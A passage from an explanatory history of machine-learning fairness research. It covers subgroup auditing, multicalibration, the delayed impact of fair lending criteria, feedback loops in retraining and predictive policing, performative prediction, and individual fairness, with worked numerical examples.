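where P(g, Y = 0) is the share of the population that belongs to g and has a negative outcome, FPR is the overall false positive rate, FPR<sub>g</sub> is the group's rate, and γ is the tolerance.

The first factor exists because nobody can estimate rates reliably for tiny groups, but it also leaves small groups with little protection. Suppose γ is 0.01. If a group's negatives make up 10% of the population, its false positive rate can differ from the overall rate by up to 10 points. If they make up 1%, the group can have any false positive rate.

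### Why auditing is as hard as learning

An auditor has to find a group that the classifier treats unfairly, if there is one. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is essentially the same problem as predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all people. If a simple rule predicts its decisions better than chance, the group that the rule picks out must have an unusual acceptance rate. Conversely, any sizeable group with an unusual acceptance rate provides a rule that predicts better than chance. In the example above, the rule "black men are accepted and everyone else is refused" correctly predicts the decision for 75% of people and is wrong only for white women.

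Learning theorists call this kind of prediction agnostic learning, because the learner doesn't assume that any available rule fits the data perfectly. Under standard assumptions, agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for rules as simple as combinations of yes-or-no attributes, so auditing is too. But the equivalence also holds for each set of data, so an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the decisions well can serve as an auditor. Anyone can confirm that a group it finds is unfairly treated by calculating the group's rate, but the algorithm may find nothing even when an unfair group exists.

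Kearns and colleagues train a fair classifier through a game like that of Agarwal and colleagues, but with far too many groups for the opponent to track a separate penalty for each. Instead, an Auditor looks for the group with the largest violation in each round and puts the whole penalty on that group. The Learner then solves a cost-sensitive classification problem, as before. One version of the algorithm provably gets close to the best fair classifier in a polynomial number of steps, if both players can solve their problems exactly. It is slow in practice because the Learner has to solve many randomly altered copies of its problem in every round. In the version the researchers tested, each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. Each player then solves one problem per round, but the theory guarantees only that the algorithm converges eventually.

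The researchers tested their algorithm on data about 1,994 American communities, to predict which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The 18 protected attributes covered race and related facts, such as the share of residents who spoke little English. Predicting low crime everywhere would give an error rate of 30%. The trained classifiers ranged from an error rate of about 12% with a violation of 0.025 to about 21% with no violation that the Auditor could find. A violation of 0.025 could mean a 10-point gap for a group whose low-crime communities make up a quarter of the data. Removing such gaps raised the number of errors by about three quarters. The test provides little evidence about decisions on individuals, since each example was a whole community. The researchers also measured errors on the same data they had used for training.

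The problem occurs in trained classifiers as well as invented ones. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up study found that common fairness methods often met their constraints for single attributes but still left substantial violations in groups defined by combinations of attributes.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, also wanted to protect a very large number of groups, but by requiring accurate scores instead of equal rates. Calibration for a few large groups is a weak protection, because a lender can satisfy it by giving everyone in a group the group's average score, which hurts the members most likely to repay. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated for every group S in a large collection. For every score v:

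|average true probability among members of S with score v − v| ≤ α

where α is the tolerance. The definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group. The groups can overlap, and they don't have to involve protected attributes. The collection might contain every group that a short combination of attributes or a small decision tree can identify.

The procedure for training such a score is simple:

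1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Look for a group and a narrow band of scores where the average score of the group's members in that band differs too much from the share with a positive outcome.
3. Shift the scores of all those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until no large enough set of people needs a correction.

The same corrections work on an existing score. Of the lender's 80 applicants in group A = 1 with a score of 0.2, 16 would repay, so the score is calibrated for the group. Suppose 20 of the 80 have steady jobs, and 10 of those 20 would repay. If the collection includes the group of people with steady jobs, the procedure raises their scores to 0.5. Only 6 of the other 60 would repay, so it then lowers those applicants' scores to 0.1.

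Each correction brings the scores closer, in total squared distance, to the true probabilities. That distance is limited at the start, so the procedure must stop. The maximum number of corrections depends on the tolerance, the width of the bands and the size of the smallest group, but not on the number of groups. Finding a group to correct is the slow part, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that it is as hard as agnostic learning, just like auditing. Each correction also changes which people the procedure checks next, so it could fit accidents of the sample. To prevent this, the researchers compute the statistics the procedure needs with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any one person's record can affect the result.

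Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Correcting an existing score raises its average squared error by less than 6α, and large corrections reduce the error. Equal error rates, by contrast, can require worse predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecast that gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecast was as good as it could be, but its error rates are unequal because it gave sunny days in the first city a much higher chance of rain than sunny days in the second. They make the same point about Tay-Sachs disease, which is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering their predicted risk to equalise error rates would help nobody, whereas multicalibration requires the predictions to be accurate within each population.

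These examples work because nobody disputes the facts about rain or the disease. Low repayment rates, however, may result from discrimination, and a multicalibrated score would reproduce them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may be justified in that case. They also note that their guarantee means little if the data don't contain the attributes that would identify a group's qualified members.

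### What lasted

The 2018 paper linked to code for its reductions method, and that code grew into the Fairlearn toolkit, which made the method widely available. Miroslav Dudík and Hanna Wallach, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote Microsoft's 2020 report on Fairlearn. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) cites both the paper and the report. *Fair Regression* (2019) adapted the method to predicting numbers, and *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) adapted it to protect the privacy of training data.

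Later work has cast doubt on the claim that training for fairness gives better results than post-processing. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that earlier comparisons often required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly while allowing other methods a small gap, and that these comparisons used methods built on models of different quality.

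Cruz and Hardt addressed the first flaw with a version of post-processing that allows a gap of any chosen size. They addressed the second with "unprocessing", which sets each group's threshold on a fair model's scores to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the scores are. They then picked the model with the most accurate unprocessed predictions and post-processed it to every level of fairness.

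They trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from recent American census surveys, and included both of Agarwal and colleagues' methods as implemented in Fairlearn. Post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within statistical uncertainty. The main reductions method was among the best of the alternatives, but took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

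Hardt helped invent post-processing, so he had a stake in the result, but he and Cruz published their code and tuned the competing methods extensively. The result also fits the 2016 theorem that post-processing works well when the original scores are nearly ideal. Fairness methods can still be useful in training, since on three of the five census datasets the most accurate scores came from a model trained with one, perhaps because such methods use more computing power.

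Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data and only equal error rates. Their method also requires each person's group when it makes a decision. A lender that has this information for past customers but may not use it for new applicants can't post-process by group, though it could still use the reductions method.

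## What did research on feedback and delayed impact show?

The reductions method and post-processing produce fair decisions for the people in a fixed dataset. Once a system is in use, its decisions change the people it judges or the data it learns from. A borrower who defaults becomes less creditworthy, an annoyed user leaves, and police officers record crimes where they are sent while similar crimes elsewhere go unrecorded. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers showed that a fairness criterion can harm the group it is meant to protect, and that retraining can make a fair system unfair.

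### When a loan helps the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a bank that lends to two groups. In their model, π<sub>j</sub>(x) is the share of group j with credit score x, and the bank's selection policy, τ<sub>j</sub>(x), is the probability that it lends to a member of the group with that score. A borrower with score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repaying raises the score by c<sub>+</sub> points, and defaulting changes it by c<sub>−</sub>, a negative number. On average, a loan therefore changes the borrower's score by:

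Δ(x) = c<sub>+</sub> ρ(x) + c<sub>−</sub> (1 − ρ(x))

Adding this up over everyone who gets a loan gives the change in the group's mean score:

Δμ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>x</sub> π<sub>j</sub>(x) τ<sub>j</sub>(x) Δ(x)

People without a loan keep the same score on average. The bank's expected profit from a loan has the same form as Δ(x), with money in place of points.

In their simulations, Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If ρ is the probability of repayment, the expected change in score is 225ρ − 150, which is positive only when ρ is above 2/3. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan. Its expected profit is then proportional to 5ρ − 4, so it lends only when ρ is above 0.8.

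Someone with a 75% chance of repaying would gain about 19 points on average from a loan, but the bank refuses because it would lose money. Someone with a 50% chance would lose about 38 points on average. If a fairness criterion pushes the bank to lend more to a disadvantaged group, the extra loans help, on average, borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 2/3 and harm those whose chance is lower.

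### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues plotted the change in a group's mean score against the share of the group that gets a loan, when the bank lends to the highest scorers first. This outcome curve rises and then falls, because each further borrower is less likely to repay than the last. The invented example below uses their simulation values, with 100 people in each group. Profit is in multiples of what the bank gains on a repaid loan.

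| Chance of repaying | People in A = 1 | People in A = 0 | Average score change from a loan | Average profit from a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 80 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 0 | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 20 | −60 | −2 |

In group A = 1, lending to 20% of the group maximises the bank's profit and raises the group's mean score by 10.5 points. The gain peaks at 14.25 points when the bank lends to 40%, then falls back to 10.5 at about 46% and to zero at about 64%. Between 46% and 64%, the group still gains, but less than it would from a bank that ignored fairness, which is an example of relative harm. Above 64%, the mean score declines, which Liu and colleagues call active harm.

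Suppose that A = 1 makes up 18% of the population and the bank maximises profit under each criterion.

| Policy | Loans in A = 1 | Loans in A = 0 | Change in mean score, A = 1 | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20% | 80% | +10.5 | 100% |
| Equality of opportunity | 40% | 51% | +14.25 | 64% |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | −9.75 | 56% |
| Best outcome for A = 1 | 40% | 80% | +14.25 | 97% |

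Because A = 1 is small, the bank loses less by accepting unprofitable applicants from that group than by refusing profitable ones from A = 0 to meet parity. Above a common acceptance rate of 40%, each additional percentage point earns the bank 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 from A = 0 and costs it 0.18 × 2 = 0.36 from A = 1, so the bank raises the rate to 80%. If A = 1 made up a quarter of the population, the bank would stop at 40%, and parity would give that group its best possible result.

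Equality of opportunity counts only the people who would repay. In the lowest band only 40% would, so the bank would have to make an average of 2.5 loans in A = 1 to reach one more person who would repay. The bank does better by refusing some good applicants in A = 0 instead. The average gain in A = 0 then falls from 42 points to 27, which is another case of levelling down.

### When each criterion helps or harms

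Liu and colleagues proved that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's mean score, provided that it lends only where the borrower can also expect to gain. This condition is met if the ratio of loss from default to gain from repayment is higher for the bank than for the borrower. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that can lose the whole loan and earns only interest. It would fail for a lender that makes money from late fees or seized collateral even when borrowers default.

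A lender never lends less to the disadvantaged group under demographic parity than under profit maximisation. Demographic parity can therefore harm the group only by causing too much lending. This happens when the group is small enough and lending to it at the other group's usual rate would lower its mean score.

Equality of opportunity can also lead to too much lending, and neither criterion is better in every case. Liu and colleagues found one kind of case where equality of opportunity is safer. In this case, the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is lower, repayment rises in a straight line with the score, and lending to everyone above the lower group's mean wouldn't harm that group. Equality of opportunity then helps the lower group whenever parity does, and at some group sizes it helps that group when parity would harm it.

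More surprisingly, equality of opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose that 30% of a minority have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest a 5% chance, while half the majority have a 90% chance and half a 70% chance. A profit-maximising bank lends to 30% of the minority and 50% of the majority. These loans reach 89% of the people in the minority who would repay, but only 56% of those in the majority. To equalise these shares at the lowest cost, the bank cuts lending to the minority from 30% to about 19%, refusing some people with a 95% chance of repaying.

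Liu and colleagues tested the model on the 2003 American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, but included only black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times its gain on a repaid loan, parity lowered the mean score of black borrowers, while equality of opportunity affected them in nearly the same way as profit maximisation. When a default cost ten times the gain, the bank's own threshold rose to about 0.91, and neither criterion made it lend enough to cause active harm.

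The simulation shows that parity can be harmful with realistic score distributions, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. The 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting are assumptions. If a default removed 300 points, a loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying would lower their score by about 19 points on average instead of raising it by 19. The repayment data also count defaults on any account, not just the new loan, so the model's estimate of how many new loans would harm their borrowers is probably too high.

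### Measurement error and a more direct objective

Liu and colleagues also proved that a bank that underestimates a group's scores lends too little to that group under both profit maximisation and parity. The same is true under equality of opportunity if the bank also underestimates the group's true positive rates. A criterion that increases lending is then more likely to help and less likely to overshoot, which is a good reason to prefer a fairness criterion when scores are biased against a group. It's less clear that this reason applies to the 2003 data, in which black borrowers defaulted more often than others with similar scores.

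Liu and colleagues also proposed an alternative to equal rates, in which the bank chooses the policy that most raises the disadvantaged group's mean score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, this gives A = 1 the same benefit as equality of opportunity and costs the bank less than 3% of its profit. The bank would still lend to A = 0 twice as often as to A = 1, so the proposal wouldn't satisfy anyone who objects to unequal access itself. It also requires a good estimate of how a loan affects people with each score, and a bank that got this wrong could harm the people it meant to help.

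Liu and colleagues found a small, exact example within fairness research of a problem that worried alignment researchers, in which a system causes harm by optimising a well-meant objective. They presented it in a form familiar at ICML, with a constrained optimisation problem, theorems and a test on credit data.

Their model covers a single round of lending. They chose this because designers usually re-evaluate a system after some time, and because wider economic changes might matter more over longer periods. The model also leaves out how applicants might respond, such as by working to raise their scores or by no longer applying after a refusal. It measures only a group's mean score, which can rise while many of its members default.

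### Why poorly served users disappear from the data

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied systems that are retrained over many rounds and whose users can leave. Their motivating case was a speech recogniser that makes more errors on minority accents. Designers usually train such a system to minimise its average error, to which a small group contributes little. The group's members therefore get worse service, some of them leave, and the next version trains on even less of their speech.

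If group k has n<sub>k</sub> users and its average loss is R<sub>k</sub>, the expected number in the next round is:

next n<sub>k</sub> = n<sub>k</sub> ν(R<sub>k</sub>) + b<sub>k</sub>

where ν(R<sub>k</sub>) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b<sub>k</sub> is the number of new users.

In one example, a system must give everybody the same number. One group wants −1 and the other wants 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the number they get and the number they want. When the groups are the same size, 0 gives the lowest average loss and is fair, and nothing changes as long as the sizes stay equal.

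Suppose the groups have 1,700 and 1,500 users by chance, 1,000 new users join each group every round, and a share e<sup>−R</sup> of existing users stays. The answer that is best on average moves to about −0.06. The larger group keeps 42% of its users and the smaller one 32%, so the next round starts with about 1,706 and 1,485 users. The gap grows by roughly a tenth each round at first, and the answer eventually settles near −1. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a fair balance is unstable in this way whenever improving the service for one group worsens it enough for another, relative to how strongly users react.

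### Training for the worst case

A designer who knew everyone's group could train the system on the group with the highest loss. Hashimoto and colleagues assumed that the designer doesn't know the groups, because many online services never collect this information. They used distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst population close to the observed one:

minimise over θ the largest value of E<sub>Q</sub>[ℓ(θ; Z)] over all populations Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r

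where θ is the model, Z a user's query, ℓ the loss, P the observed population and D the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The designer picks the smallest group share worth protecting, α<sub>min</sub>, and sets r = (1/α<sub>min</sub> − 1)<sup>2</sup>. Any group at least that large is then itself one of the populations Q, so its average loss can't exceed the quantity that the designer minimises.

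In practice, the designer picks a cut-off η and trains the model to minimise the average of max(ℓ − η, 0)<sup>2</sup>. Examples with a loss below η add nothing to this average, and the others contribute the square of the amount by which their loss exceeds η. If η is 0.5, a loss of 1.5 counts 25 times as much as a loss of 0.7.

If the worst loss stays low enough in every round, no group's share falls below α<sub>min</sub>. Hashimoto and colleagues admitted that this condition is hard to check, so the case for the method depends partly on experiments. They simulated two equal groups that a single classifier could serve well. With ordinary training, small random differences grew, and in most runs one group's accuracy dropped quickly after about 300 rounds. Training for the worst case kept accuracy at about 80%.

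They also tested text autocompletion on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. They trained ten systems by applying each of the two methods to five mixes of tweets, then paid 1,000 people online to retype tweets using the systems. For African-American English, robust training raised the median satisfaction score from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for Standard-American English.

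In the experiment behind this result, the researchers assigned people to a dialect by giving them tweets to copy, so the participants didn't necessarily speak it. The researchers also calculated later rounds from the survey answers rather than observing whether people left over time. Participants' comments suggest that they particularly valued help with slang, which the training loss didn't measure.

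Worst-case training also has trouble distinguishing a neglected minority from bad data, because both produce large losses. An attacker could exploit this by submitting examples that no model can fit. Hashimoto and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. Open Philanthropy funded their work and also supported alignment research.

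### Police who find crime where they look

The best-known example of feedback comes from predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac published a study of PredPol, one such commercial program. Lum's summary of the study, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (HRDAG, 2016), describes it as demonstrating how such software may amplify existing bias in the justice system.

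Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the results with estimates of drug use from public health surveys. They found that the algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. PredPol replied to such criticism by saying it used no data on race, but crime records can reflect past bias even if they don't mention race. The Markup (2021) made a better objection when it pointed out that the study didn't use predictions PredPol had made for a real police force.

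*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017; presented at FAT* in 2018) explained the effect with an urn. One officer patrols two areas, A and B, and the urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, labelled with its area. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the area on its label. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball for that area.

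If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols in area A is random, and its average equals A's share of the balls at the start. If past policing put 80 of the first 100 balls in A, the officer will probably keep going there about 80% of the time. The system never detects that the crime rates are equal, because each patrol adds records only for the area it visits.

If the crime rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. With n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> balls and crime rates λ<sub>A</sub> and λ<sub>B</sub>, the probability that the next new ball is for area A is:

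n<sub>A</sub> λ<sub>A</sub> / (n<sub>A</sub> λ<sub>A</sub> + n<sub>B</sub> λ<sub>B</sub>)

In an urn model of predictive policing, drawing a ball decides which of two areas an officer patrols, and crime found there adds balls for that area. The area with more crime gains balls faster, and more balls bring more patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that the officer eventually spends all their time there, even if the two crime rates are 10% and 11%.

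The process can take extremely long to approach this limit. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the number of balls for B must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of A's balls to B's halves. The process is faster if the crime rates differ more or if the program stops using old records, as PredPol does.

Ensign and colleagues therefore also ran simulations with Oakland data, in which 1% of the balls disappeared each day. They used the two regions with the most recorded incidents and one chosen at random.

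| Region | Past recorded incidents | Estimated drug offences per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Random | 7 | 2.36 |

The first region had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random region but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug crime. A split proportional to crime would have given it 57% of patrols when paired with the second region and 61% when paired with the random one. Within 1,000 simulated days, it was receiving nearly all patrols in both cases. Including crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where officers go, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

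The remedy is to discard some of the records of crimes that officers discover. If one area receives 90% of the patrols and the other 10%, the program ignores 90% of the crimes discovered in the first area and 10% of those in the second. The chance of adding a ball is then proportional to λ<sub>A</sub> for one area and λ<sub>B</sub> for the other, with the same multiplier for both. Police could filter PredPol's data this way without changing the program. In simulations with this filter, its predictions fluctuated widely around the correct shares.

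The remedy works only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop people more readily in one neighbourhood, the program will learn the wrong crime rates even without feedback. Ensign and colleagues acknowledged this and noted strong evidence that crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime.

### Simulation and performative prediction

Later, D'Amour and colleagues at Google used simulations to study more than one step. Their software, ML-fairness-gym (2020), lets a system make decisions about an artificial population and then updates the population. Fabris and colleagues describe it as covering lending, college admissions, the monitoring of sites for incidents and vaccine allocation. In the admissions version, students can change their own features, for example by taking preparation courses, a strategic response missing from the lending model.

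Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, removed the need to know in advance how decisions affect people. Their algorithm estimates a new classifier's delayed impact from data on what happened after earlier decisions. It keeps the probability of returning a classifier with an unfair long-term effect below a limit that the user sets.

A more general theory also appeared in 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. The central quantity is the performative risk of a model θ:

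risk(θ) = E<sub>Z ~ D(θ)</sub>[ℓ(Z; θ)]

where D(θ) is the population that results from using θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this population is the same for every model.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the population it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower risk after deployment. A stable model may not be optimal. Suppose there are only two models. When model 1 is deployed, it makes errors on 10% of the resulting population, and model 2 would make errors on 12%. When model 2 is deployed, it makes errors on 5%, and model 1 would make errors on 4%. Model 2 is optimal, but retraining replaces it with model 1, after which the population changes and the error rate doubles to 10%.

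*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes delayed impact as a case of performative prediction, a framework that didn't exist when Liu and colleagues wrote. The framework doesn't specify whose interests the loss should measure. This matters because, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, a lender whose loss depends on accuracy can get better results when borrowers become less creditworthy and therefore easier to classify.

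### What the 2025–2026 studies found

Valdrighi and colleagues also asked when a fairer lending policy that looks more expensive on past data would be better for both the bank and its applicants after deployment. They considered a form of fairness that helps the worst-off group without reducing lending to anyone. Giving this fairness more weight is better for both if lending to disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point makes them cost the bank less in future than refusing them would. The values in the 2018 simulation suggest that this can happen, since at a repayment probability of 0.8 the bank expects to break even and the borrower gains 30 points on average.

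If fairness means equal outcomes and the bank may reach it by lending less to the better-off group, the condition also requires the bank's gain from the disadvantaged group to exceed its loss from the other group. Earlier theory had also found both harms and benefits. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) cites one model in which repeatedly applying parity or equality of opportunity widens disparities, and another in which affirmative action, under specified conditions, brings long-term benefits after short-term losses.

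In *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), applicants respond to a lender's decisions, and people gradually stop applying if the lender often refuses their group. A lender trained for equality of opportunity met that criterion early and then behaved much like one that only maximised profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. A lender trained to equalise wealth served nearly everyone, closed the wealth gap and earned about two thirds of the maximum profit.

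These studies still rely on simulated borrowers because, as Palit and colleagues explain, a credit dataset shows what happened under only one lending policy, and testing policies that might harm people would be unethical and could break fair-lending rules. The results therefore depend on how well the simulation matches reality, as *FairSense* (2025) acknowledges for its own simulations of lending, policing and opioid risk.

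In the simulation by Palit and colleagues, a borrower who repays becomes richer, but a borrower who defaults loses nothing. Lending to nearly everyone therefore can't make borrowers poorer, which favours the policy that performed best. The simulation also can't reproduce the harm that Liu and colleagues found in 2018, which came from loans to people who were likely to default.

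## What did theoretical computer scientists change?

Theoretical computer scientists study what computers can do efficiently, and they publish proofs more often than experiments. A few of them took up fairness around 2011. They started by defining fairness, then worked out what had to be given up to satisfy the definition. This approach later shaped many fairness papers at NIPS and ICML.

### Similar people, similar treatment

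The work began with an objection to demographic parity, the requirement that a company select from two groups at equal rates. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave examples in which a company meets this requirement and is still plainly unfair. In one, the most talented members of a minority study engineering, while the most talented members of the majority study finance. An employer who doesn't know this and recruits only from finance will choose the wrong people from the minority. In another, an advertiser shows a product to both groups equally often, but picks minority members who are likely to want it and majority members who aren't.

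Dwork and colleagues proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Their definition needs a distance d(x, y), from 0 to 1, that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. The classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome. It is fair if, for every two people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between two people's chances of a yes. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

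Suppose the lender in the opening example measures the distance between two applicants by the difference in their scores. People with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 are 0.6 apart, so their chances of a loan may differ by at most 60 percentage points. The lender's original rule breaks this condition because it approves everyone with 0.8 and nobody with 0.2. Any sharp cut-off would also break it, because people just above and just below the cut-off have similar scores but get opposite decisions. This is why the definition allows random decisions.

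A fair classifier always exists, because the lender could give everybody the same chance of approval. The lender can find the best one by solving a linear program that minimises its expected loss, with a constraint for every pair of people. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best rule approves a random 60% of the people with a score of 0.8 and nobody else. The expected number of errors rises from 40 to about 57.

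The approval rates are then 30% in group A = 0 and 12% in group A = 1. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest such gap a fair classifier can produce equals the "Earthmover distance" between the groups, the least total movement that would turn one group's distribution into the other's. Here, 30% of one group would have to move a distance of 0.6, which gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the 18-point gap. Individual fairness therefore guarantees near-parity only if the groups are already similar. For designers who want parity anyway, Dwork and colleagues proposed applying the condition only to pairs within the same group and matching the two groups with as little movement as possible.

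### The debt to differential privacy

Dwork had earlier helped to invent differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics from a database without revealing much about anyone in it. The answer to a query must be almost equally likely whether or not the database includes a particular person. If x and y are two databases that differ in k records, a is any answer, and ε sets how strict the standard is, then:

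P(M(x) = a) ≤ e<sup>εk</sup> P(M(y) = a)

Differential privacy is a special case of the fairness definition in which databases replace people, εk is the distance between two databases, and D is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same output under each database.

Dwork and colleagues also borrowed the exponential mechanism from privacy research. Their version replaces each person with a randomly chosen stand-in, who is much more likely to be someone close by. This is faster than solving the linear program. They proved that the average distance between people and their stand-ins stays bounded if the data have few dimensions, in a technical sense. They also constructed cases in which every fair method must move people a distance that grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions.

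### Who chooses the distance?

The definition is only as good as the distance, and Dwork and colleagues described justifying one as among the most challenging parts of their work. They suggested that a regulator might impose the distance or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Credit scores could be a starting point, but someone who thinks that past discrimination lowered the scores of group A = 1 would reject the score difference as a distance, and with it the lender's "fair" rule. Chouldechova and Roth likewise wrote in 2018 that agreeing on a distance seems to require solving a hard fairness problem first.

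Philosophical readers have raised similar doubts. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects the definition to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, but objects that the definition compares only people who are similar. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks what "similar" means and points to Christina Ilvento's proposal to use a human arbiter.

Two papers at NeurIPS 2018 required less information about the distance between people. In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum assumed only noisy estimates of the distance between random pairs of people, and guaranteed similar treatment on average between a very large number of groups. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung, Kearns and Roth assumed a judge who can recognise an unfair decision but can't say how unfair it is. Both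 papers still assume that a correct distance exists. Chouldechova and Roth wanted methods that would work with human judges whose judgements don't fit any single distance.

### From theory conferences to NIPS and ICML

*Fairness Through Awareness* appeared in 2012 at Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, a theory conference. Four of its five authors, Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi and Omer Reingold, were theorists, and the fifth, Richard Zemel, worked in machine learning. They thanked Jon Kleinberg and Aaron Roth for helpful discussions, and both men later wrote fairness papers of their own. The main-track papers by this circle include:

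| Theorists | Main-track fairness papers |
|---|---|
| Dwork and Pitassi | *Learning Fair Representations* (ICML 2013) |
| Hardt | *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (NIPS 2016), *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (NIPS 2017), *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (ICML 2018) |
| Kleinberg | *On Fairness and Calibration* (NIPS 2017) |
| Kearns and Roth | *Fairness in Learning* (NIPS 2016), *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* and *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection* (ICML 2017), *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (ICML 2018), *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (NeurIPS 2018) |
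| Reingold | *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (ICML 2018), *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (NeurIPS 2018) |

Of the 12 fairness papers at NIPS in 2016 and 2017 and the eight in ICML's two sessions in 2018, six have at least one of the seven theorists in the table as an author. Counting more people as theorists would raise the number. For example, Guy Rothblum, who often worked with Reingold, co-wrote *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*. Chouldechova and Roth's reference list gives NIPS or ICML as the venue for 16 papers, and 12 of these have at least one of the seven as an author. That list probably overstates the theorists' share, because Roth is one of the seven and the survey was about theory.

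Theorists probably influenced the form of fairness papers more than their numbers would suggest. Kamiran and Calders started in 2009 with a procedure, relabelling some of the training data, and measured how much discrimination it removed. Dwork and colleagues, whose paper has no experiments, started with a definition and asked whether anyone could satisfy it, how quickly, and what they would have to give up.

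Exact definitions made new kinds of results possible. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem, Hardt and colleagues proved an optimality result for post-processing, and the work on subgroup fairness and multicalibration gave reductions to known learning problems. Readers can check these results without collecting any data. Critics later argued that this abstraction had narrowed the field.

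### The meetings of 2018

On 18 and 19 March 2018, about fifty experts from universities, companies and government met in Philadelphia to assess the theoretical foundations of fairness research. The Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computer scientists set research agendas, ran the meeting with money from the National Science Foundation. In June, Dwork and Rothblum organised a morning workshop on fairness at STOC, one of the main theory conferences. Dwork, Kearns and Pitassi spoke at the workshop.

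Chouldechova and Roth wrote up the Philadelphia discussions as a research agenda. They called the basic science of fairness "nascent" and asked for definitions that protect individuals better than group averages do, without requiring agreement on how to measure the similarity between people. They also wanted more work on biased data, feedback, and tasks other than classification.

One item on the agenda, how fair procedures combine, came directly from experience with privacy. When an analyst combines several differentially private procedures, the guarantee weakens gradually, so engineers can build large systems from small private parts. Fairness guarantees do not hold up as well when procedures are combined. For example, suppose the same people apply to two employers, and each employer satisfies demographic parity by interviewing half of the men and half of the women. If the employers pick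 the same women but different men, every man gets an interview and half the women get none.

To find out who repays, a lender may have to make some loans that it expects to lose money on. Chouldechova and Roth also asked who should bear the burden of such experiments, and whether some are unethical. They cited a result showing that this burden can fall on one part of the population, and can grow for those people when the system also learns from the majority.

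### Did famous names help?

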